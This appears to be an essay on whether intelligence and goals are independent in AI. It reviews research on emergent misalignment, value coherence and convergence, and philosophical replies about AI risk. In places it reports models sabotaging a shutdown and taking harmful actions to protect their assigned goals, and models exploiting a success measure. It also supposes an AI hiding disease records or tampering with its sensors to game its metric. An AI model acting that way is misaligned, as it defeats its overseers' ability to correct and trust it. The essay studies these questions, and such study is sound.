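Changing one tendency in a model can change many others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer coding requests with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that learning this one behavior made the model broadly misaligned. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

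Others have since produced emergent misalignment with different training subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models, each narrowly fine-tuned on one subject: medicine, finance or sports. Each model answered 168 prompts from outside its training subject, eight times per prompt, for a total of 1,344 answers per model. The medical model's answers were misaligned 26.8% of the time, the finance model's 34.5% and the sports model's 27.3%.

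The researchers also took pairs of good and bad answers written by the medical model and measured whether fine-tuning had made each model more inclined towards the bad one. In nine of the ten pairs in a validation set, all three models had shifted towards the bad answer. Because the medical model wrote the answers, the shift in the finance and sports models suggests that different kinds of narrow training push a model in a similar direction.

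These results are good evidence that a language model's values are entangled with one another. Whether those values are tied to capability is a separate question. Suppose that honesty, kindness and caution are so closely connected in a model that training always raises or lowers them together. Developers would struggle to make a model that was kind but dishonest, but they might still be able to make one that was unkind, dishonest and reckless, and as good at maths as ever. Entanglement would limit which sets of values they could easily produce, but it wouldn't stop them from combining high intelligence with bad values. Entanglement also differs from Taylor's obliqueness thesis, since these experiments changed the models' training data rather than their intelligence.

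The results on capability are mixed. Graham and colleagues tested several fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, and most did no worse than the original. But the version trained on insecure code lost 16 points, and one that had learned to exploit the stated measure of success instead of doing the work lost 20. A variant of the latter, trained on answers that contained more reasoning, lost only 9.

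The lower maths scores fit damage from particular training data better than a general effect of bad values, because some models with bad values did not lose points. One of these had learned a set of individually harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, and it often expressed Nazi ideas.

There is a further problem with using these models as examples of intelligent agents with bad goals, which is that they contradict themselves. Graham and colleagues wrote 175 clear questions on which a coherent agent should have one position, and put each to every model 20 times. Another AI model then sorted the answers into groups, so that answers in different groups could not all be sincere views of a single agent. The measure of incoherence is the entropy of the groups:

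H = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. If all 20 answers are compatible, H is 0. If they split evenly into two incompatible groups, H is ln 2, or about 0.69. Raising *e* to the power H gives the effective number of positions, which is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06, or about 1.06 positions per question. Fine-tuning raised the figure by 0.10 to 0.85. When asked 20 times to describe itself, the model trained on insecure code described five incompatible identities. The Hitler model was as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. It seems to have learned to bring up Hitler, which does not mean it has his goals.

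These incoherent models are therefore not a good real example of the weak form, but their incoherence may come from narrow training rather than from their values. When Graham and colleagues mixed harmless material into the training of two models with politically slanted views on economics, coherence returned to normal, though they ran only a few trials. Mixing in other data can also have a drawback, since Wang and colleagues found that adding ordinary chat made their medical models' reasoning less like the original's.

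### Do larger models have more coherent values?

Taylor's argument about resolving inconsistent values implies that more capable systems will have more consistent preferences. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Utility Engineering*, a 2025 paper by Mazeika and colleagues. According to Graham and colleagues, Mazeika's team gave models thousands of choices between two options and fitted a utility function to each model's answers.

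They used a method named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which treats each option as having an average score μ and some random variation σ. The model chooses A over B with probability

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the area under a standard bell curve up to that point. If A's average score is 2, B's is 1 and both have a variation of 1, the model should choose A about 76% of the time. Circular choices, like those of the agent with the fruit, fit badly. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved steadily as models got larger.

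Critics doubt that the fitted scores are really values. Some of the choices required a model to choose which country's citizens it would save, so a model with no preference might have answered based on a faint association with a country's name. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

An agent that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B, but Ajayi and colleagues found that models at every level of capability often don't. Other researchers found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on its task, and that its stated preferences don't predict how it behaves on real tasks.

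Researchers disagree about whether models become more or less coherent as they get larger. Hägele and colleagues (2026) divided models' errors into a systematic part and a random part, and found that the random share grows as models get larger and reason for longer, which would make larger models less coherent. Graham and colleagues replied that most of the usual measures of consistency show the opposite trend in the same data.

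An experiment on shutting models down shows how hard it is to infer a goal from behaviour. Researchers told models to work through a series of problems and to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. But most of the resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that accepting shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. There is still evidence that models sometimes act to keep their goals or values, and *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) examines when this happens.

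Even if coherence does rise with capability, a perfectly coherent agent can still want paperclips.

### Do models end up with the same values?

It would matter more if capable models came to have the same values. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, report something like this. They asked 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. They paired each question with 625 descriptions of a situation, so each model gave about 150,000 answers. They then converted the answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values and compared them with the scores of about 95,000 human respondents. They found that the models' scores clustered at the edge of the human range, and that later generations of the GPT, Qwen and Llama families clustered more tightly than earlier ones.

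Their own figures make the convergence look weaker. The average spread was 0.159 for the leading closed models and 0.110 for the open models, which were mostly smaller. GPT-5 had a spread of 0.150, compared with 0.099 for the much older GPT-3.5. The models also differ a good deal from one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.505 from the average human score and Doubao 1.5 is 0.536 from it, so the two must be at least 0.969 apart, compared with an average distance of 0.527 between humans.

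*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found a different set of shared values. The researchers collected realistic questions and answers, and had people rate how close each answer was to their own thoughts. Those people had also taken a standard values test, so the researchers could link each answer to the values of the people it appealed to. When 44 models rated the answers in the same way, they favoured benevolence, security and self-direction over tradition, power and achievement. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, rank stimulation first for nine of the twelve closed models they list, and don't put security in the top three for any model on their list.

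Both studies found common tendencies, but not the same ones. This may be because the tests don't measure anything stable. In their review *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) report that researchers still debate whether such tests capture real patterns in a model or only skilful imitation. Zhang and colleagues raised one model's score for power from 0.44 to 0.85 just by changing the prompt. The network didn't change, so neither did whatever intelligence it had.

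Zhang and colleagues give two explanations for the convergence they found. One is that companies train their models to be safe and agreeable, which has no particular connection with intelligence. The other is that models have to compress what they learn. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that a model can memorise about 3.64 bits per parameter (each adjustable number in its network), so a model with 8 billion parameters could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, far less than the text it learns from. It has to discard details and keep general rules, and the researchers suggest that these include rules for weighing one consideration against another.

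The compression explanation would connect values with capability if better compression led to the same values whatever the text, but nothing in the survey shows that it does. All the models compress human writing, much of it the same, and that alone might well lead them to similar rules. The developers' choices also matter. Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after assistant training and found that it moved Qwen's values almost straight towards the human average, but moved the early Llama models' values in a considerably different direction.

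### Do language models learn knowledge and values together?

Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models at all. The argument starts from the number of possibilities that any agent faces. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would have 30⁶⁰ sequences to consider, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could examine them all, and the real world is far less tidy than chess. Heylighen calls this the frame problem, and draws the following conclusions from it:

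1. An intelligent agent must ignore almost everything and attend only to what is relevant.
2. Judging what is relevant takes values, because they determine what deserves attention.
3. Language models get this sense of relevance from human writing. They predict plausible continuations, and people mostly write things that their readers will find both true and morally acceptable.
4. A model therefore learns knowledge and values in the same process. It will complete "Killing innocent people is" with "morally wrong" and not with "OK".
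5. Forcing a model to judge everything by a single goal would discard this learned sense of relevance and bring the frame problem back. The model would become less intelligent, even at achieving that goal.

On this account, a language model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory would never propose using human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training would make the idea plausible.

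Heylighen is probably right about how today's models come to have the values they express, but his account connects those values with the people who wrote the training text, not with the model's intelligence. If most human writing had praised cruelty, the same process would have taught a model to praise it just as fluently. Similarly, students who learn physics from one textbook will all use the same symbols, and the best students will use them most reliably, even though understanding physics doesn't lead people to those particular symbols.

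Shared text could also explain a correlation between capability and values. The most capable models have usually been trained on more human text and had more training as assistants, so they could have similar values, and express them more consistently, even if intelligence contributed nothing. The value surveys compared existing models, so they can't separate the effect of training from the effect of intelligence. To do that, researchers would have to train models on bodies of text that express very different values, and see whether the models' values grew more alike as the models became more capable.

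Emergent misalignment is evidence against Heylighen's claim that unethical continuations are so improbable that models "will simply not make them". A modest amount of extra training made about a third of one model's answers misaligned. This shouldn't be very surprising, since human writing includes crime novels, propaganda and war memoirs, and a model that predicts text well must be able to continue those too.

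Heylighen also holds that language models have no goals of their own and get their goals from users. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because a system that will apply the same skills to almost any goal a user gives it is a fairly good example of goals and capability varying separately, even if its training makes it refuse some goals.

The fifth step is the one that threatens the strong form, because it implies that an agent with one overriding goal would do worse at that goal than an agent with many values. One reply is that the goal itself can guide what the agent attends to, just as it can guide what the agent chooses to research. Chess programs have only the goal of winning, and they win without examining 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. Heylighen could answer that chess has fixed rules and a small board, whereas an agent in the open world needs many partly independent values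 to notice dangers and opportunities that its main goal would not lead it to look for.

None of the fine-tuning experiments settles this. Researchers gave models a bias, a loyalty or a lower regard for one value, but left most of what the models had learned from human writing in place. To test the prediction, they would have to train one model to care only about a single outcome, and pay or instruct an equally well-trained ordinary model to bring about the same outcome. They could then compare the two on long, open-ended tasks. If the single-minded model kept falling behind however its developers trained it, that would be the best evidence yet against the strong form.

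## Which form does the argument for AI risk need?

If single-minded models kept falling behind ordinary ones, the strong form would be in trouble. How much this would matter for AI risk depends on what the argument for that risk assumes. There are several versions of the argument, but it usually goes roughly like this:

1. People may build AI systems that are far better than humans at planning and at getting what they want.
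2. Being that capable does not guarantee that a system has good goals.
3. The methods people use leave a substantial chance that at least one such system will have a terminal goal that conflicts with human survival or welfare.
4. A capable system with such a goal would have a reason to gain power and to stop people from changing its goal or switching it off.
5. People might be unable to stop it.
6. So there is a substantial chance of catastrophe.

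Step 2 relies on the orthogonality thesis, but the weak form is enough. If a superintelligence with a terrible goal is possible, high intelligence can't guarantee a good goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses the thesis this way to claim that training a very capable system "doesn't guarantee" that it will care about human welfare or be averse to power. Step 4 depends on instrumental convergence, and Thorstad argues that this step needs a stronger version of instrumental convergence than anyone has established.

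The weak form doesn't support step 3. Suppose that 1,000 companies each train a superintelligence. In one world, 999 of the systems care about people and one wants only paperclips. In another, the numbers are reversed. The weak form is true in both worlds, so it is no evidence about which is more like ours.

In one respect, the argument needs less than the weak form, because it doesn't need almost every goal to be possible. Step 2 would still be true if no superintelligence could want paperclips but some could want to enrich one company at everyone else's expense. The thesis could also be false in a way that still left people in danger, for example if every advanced AI ended up caring only about its own survival.

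In another respect, the argument needs more than the weak form. Armstrong's machine with a built-in gunman is enough to establish the weak form, but nobody would build one by accident. If every superintelligence with a harmful goal needed machinery like that, the weak form would still be true, but step 3 would be hard to believe. The strong form removes this obstacle, because it implies that a harmful agent need not be any more contrived than a kind one. But we can't infer which agents training will produce even from the strong form. The argument therefore also needs something close to empirical orthogonality, though only for harmful goals that training might plausibly lead to.

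### Building a nice AI, or botching it

On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives two practical conclusions that depend on the thesis. One is that it is possible to build a nice AI. The other is that it is possible to botch the attempt, and that a botched AI "will not automatically decide to be nice instead".

Both are about what people could build, so neither follows from the weak form alone. A nice superintelligence might be possible but have a design that no human could find. Yudkowsky therefore adds implementation dependence, the claim that feasible methods could produce both kinds of AI. He also describes a more ambitious claim, that at least one feasible method would let developers give an advanced AI whatever goal they chose. If so, anyone who could also describe a good goal precisely enough could build an AI that had it.

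The conclusion about botched AI relies on goal preservation. Suppose developers want an AI to reduce disease, and they reward it when the number of recorded cases falls. The AI ends up wanting low numbers, and discovers that the easiest way to get them is to stop doctors from keeping records. It may understand that the developers cared about patients and that its own goal is a mistake, but this gives it no reason to change the goal. If it rewrote itself to care about patients too, doctors would record more cases, which is a bad result by its present goal.

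Developers could try to build an AI that wants to find out what they meant and do that. Such an AI would correct many of their other errors, but only because they had got this one goal right.

### Müller and Cannon's charge

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard argument for AI risk switches between two meanings of "intelligence". They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think each premise is true under a suitable interpretation, but that no single interpretation makes both true.

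On their account, the premise about losing control is about *general intelligence*, which is human intelligence taken much further. People can ask whether their goals are worth having, so a superintelligence should be able to do this too. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find means to a given goal. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

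Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by taking "intelligence" to mean general intelligence throughout. But someone brought up to count grains of sand could think about that goal and give it up, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligence couldn't do the same.

They then try reading "intelligence" as instrumental throughout the argument. Programs such as AlphaGo already play Go better than any human but pose no threat, because they consider only the board. To be dangerous, a Go program would have to realise that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, and a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can widen its view that far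 would stop before considering whether winning at Go matters.

### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its terminal goal and expects that it sometimes would, but he doubts that it would often change the goal as a result.

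He imagines a paperclip maximiser considering whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Like any agent choosing a successor, it would judge the change by its present goal, so it would usually keep that goal.

In one unusual case, the maximiser would decide differently. A more powerful AI captures it and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor will smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it comes across if the maximiser refuses, but will make and look after 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. The maximiser obeys because that leads to more paperclips, though Häggström notes that under some theories of rational choice it might have reason to resist this kind of blackmail. The maximiser can therefore reflect on its goal and even abandon it, using only means-end reasoning.

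Müller and Cannon also list thoughts that a Go machine seems unable to have on the standard picture, such as that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. Häggström answers that considering a statement is different from concluding that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the Moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence will lead it to conclude that it isn't. It can also consider whether killing everyone has "negative utility". If that means fewer wins at Go, the statement is false unless killing everyone reduces the number of wins. If it means less pleasure and more suffering, the machine can know that the statement is true and still not care.

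This answers the objection that the argument switches meanings. A machine that escapes human control may have to be able to think about anything, including its own goal. It can still want to win at Go without any arbitrary limit on its thinking, as long as that thinking leaves its motives unchanged. In the same way, a person can understand exactly why a collector prizes a misprinted stamp without wanting one.

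Müller and Cannon consider whether a machine could see that its goal was wrong and pursue it anyway. They think this possibility needs a separate defence, and that the argument for AI risk would then no longer need orthogonality. But a highly intelligent machine of this kind is an example of what the orthogonality thesis claims is possible, so the argument would still need the thesis.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a highly intelligent paperclip-making machine couldn't see that ecosystems were worth more than paperclips by some more fundamental standard. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for that reason would never have had the simple goal of making paperclips. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He acknowledges a weak point in this reply. It assumes that a stable goal of making paperclips is possible,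 which is part of what is in dispute.

The assumption would be wrong if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would have to act on. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It is essentially the objection from moral truth, so Müller and Cannon's charge succeeds only if that objection does.

Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but thinks we should give it some probability, which lowers the estimated risk without eliminating it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the Tall Order is false. Four premises with an 80% chance each gave the objection from moral truth about a 41% chance of success. On those figures, the risk would fall to 0.59 × 10%, or about 5.9%. It would fall by less if the true morality might require human extinction. If only pleasure mattered, for example, a perfectly moral superintelligence might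 rearrange all matter, including our brains, to produce as much pleasure as possible.

People do revise their goals, but Häggström suggests that this is because they don't know clearly what they want, not because they are smarter than a paperclip maximiser would be. Real AI systems could easily be just as unclear about their goals, which might then change as they reflected. But the change needn't be for the better. In a discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, one commenter imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become much more intelligent but stay loyal to their own countries, because their loyalty never came from argument. An AI that started out kind could also reason its way to something worse.

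Müller and Cannon still accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and that the risk to humanity is worth investigating in case their argument is wrong.

### Broader definitions of intelligence

Many people would hesitate to call a machine intelligent if it devoted itself to something worthless. Defining intelligence as skill at achieving goals seems to leave out the ability to judge what is worth doing, which is an important part of intelligence.

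In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that intelligence, like health, is a "thick" concept, one that evaluates as well as describes. On their view, any definition of human-level AI involves choices about what is valuable. OpenAI's charter, for instance, refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Other proposals test whether a system can turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 in a few months, or go into an ordinary American home and make coffee.

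These definitions reflect the values of the people who chose the tests, but a machine could pass all three tests without sharing those values. For example, it might make its million by fraud.

The risk argument could drop the word "intelligent" if someone instead defined intelligence so that it requires reasonable goals. As with the machine that builds Dyson spheres, the danger would be the same whatever we called the system.

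A broad definition of intelligence would be more than a choice of words if good planning and good judgement about goals depended on each other. Whether they do is a factual question that a definition can't settle. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that they do, but the risk argument doesn't require intelligence and values to be completely separate. An AI might need many values to plan well, and some of them could still be dangerous, just as many conquerors loved music and their children but also valued conquest.

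### From possible to likely

Another complaint is that people defend the thesis as a claim about what is possible and then rely on it as a claim about what is likely. One critic distinguishes three claims that get mixed up:

- An intelligent AI will not necessarily be friendly.
- There is a substantial chance that it will be unfriendly.
- Intelligence and goals have almost nothing to do with each other, so AI will almost certainly be unfriendly.

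The last claim rests on there being vastly many possible goals, of which only a tiny fraction are compatible with human survival. This makes disaster nearly certain only if an AI gets its goal more or less at random. Almost every possible page of letters is gibberish, yet most printed pages make sense because people choose what to print. Training gives developers much less control over an AI's goal than people have over what they print, so anyone making the argument has to show how much less. The critic adds that almost all developers want AI that is compatible with human life, and that if friendly AI came first, a later paperclip maximiser would have little hope of taking over.

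The critic blames Bostrom's and Armstrong's wording for some of the confusion, but doesn't think either meant to mislead anyone. Bostrom is mostly careful. He describes each combination of intelligence and goal as "logically possible", and concludes only that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share values such as curiosity and benevolence. However, he also refers to "the independence of intelligence and final goals implied by the orthogonality thesis", though the thesis doesn't imply that the two are statistically independent.

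Bostrom separately claimed that a simple goal, such as calculating pi, would be easier to build into an AI than human values. That was more plausible in 2012 than it is now. Language models learn from human writing, so it may well be easier to get one to express ordinary human values than to give it the sole goal of calculating pi.

In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong says he is not trying to show that intelligence and goals vary freely "in any dynamical sense". He expects particular teams to build the first AIs using particular methods, probably aiming at a narrow range of goals. For these designers, he writes, the thesis is "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence isn't enough to guarantee good goals, which is almost exactly what the critic says the thesis can support.

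Armstrong's paper opens with scientists of very different moral character, from Darwin to Ishii, and takes them as a hint that high intelligence doesn't strongly affect people's ethics. That is a claim about how intelligence and ethics actually vary. He concludes that "there are no shortcuts" to learning about an intelligent agent's goals, which is too strong. Being a doctor doesn't guarantee that someone wants to help patients, but it is good evidence that they do. Intelligence could be evidence about goals in the same way.

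The complaint is therefore fair about some of their sentences, but not about the theses they set out to defend. It also applies to the end of Häggström's reply, where he concludes that the argument survives because the risk is still above zero, then explains in a footnote that he doesn't mean a tiny risk. His own estimate is around 10% for the next 100 years. That figure can't follow from two premises about what is possible, so it has to come from his views about how AI will develop, which he sets out in a book.

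### If the strong form failed

If strange goals made agents less capable, AI might be less dangerous, depending on which goals had this effect and how large it was.

| How the strong form might fail | What it would mean for people |
|---|---|
| Strange goals carry a small handicap | Little change, since luck could easily outweigh it |
| Strange goals carry a very large handicap | Some protection, if kinder AIs exist and can contain the others |
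| Kind values make systems more capable | Training for capability would tend to produce kind systems |
| Human values are unusually hard to hold | Kind AIs would be rarer or weaker than others |
| Powerful agents can keep only goals about their own inputs | No stable paperclip maximisers, but no AIs that care about people either |
| Only the pursuit of growth or power survives | Very dangerous, whatever developers intended |

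Even a very large handicap might not protect people by itself. The strong form compares agents with the same resources, and people would be much weaker than either. Suppose a kind superintelligence could do the work of a million engineers, and a paperclip maximiser running on the same hardware could do only a tenth as much. The maximiser could still do the work of 100,000 engineers.

The third row is the reassuring one, because it would make harmful goals less likely to arise. Railton suggests that moral responsiveness and general intelligence depend on each other, which would have this effect if it were true of machines.

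Christiano instead expected an exception to the thesis to be bad news, because he thought it was more likely to rule out human values than the goal of making paperclips. If powerful agents could keep only goals about their own inputs, a possibility he raised on Arbital, developers would have to make helping people the best way for an AI to get high readings, even as it became better at tampering with its sensors and keeping people away from them. He said that his doubts about the thesis might make him more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about controlling AI, and that his optimism came from faith in humanity and in AI researchers.

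Advanced AIs might also tend to settle on one of several goals. Häggström, developing a suggestion of Armstrong's, treats an AI's revisions of its goal as a path through the space of possible goals. The path could end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but in only one place if the Tall Order is true. If there were a few possible end points, developers would have to work out which of them people could live with, and start the AI close enough to one of those for it to end up there.
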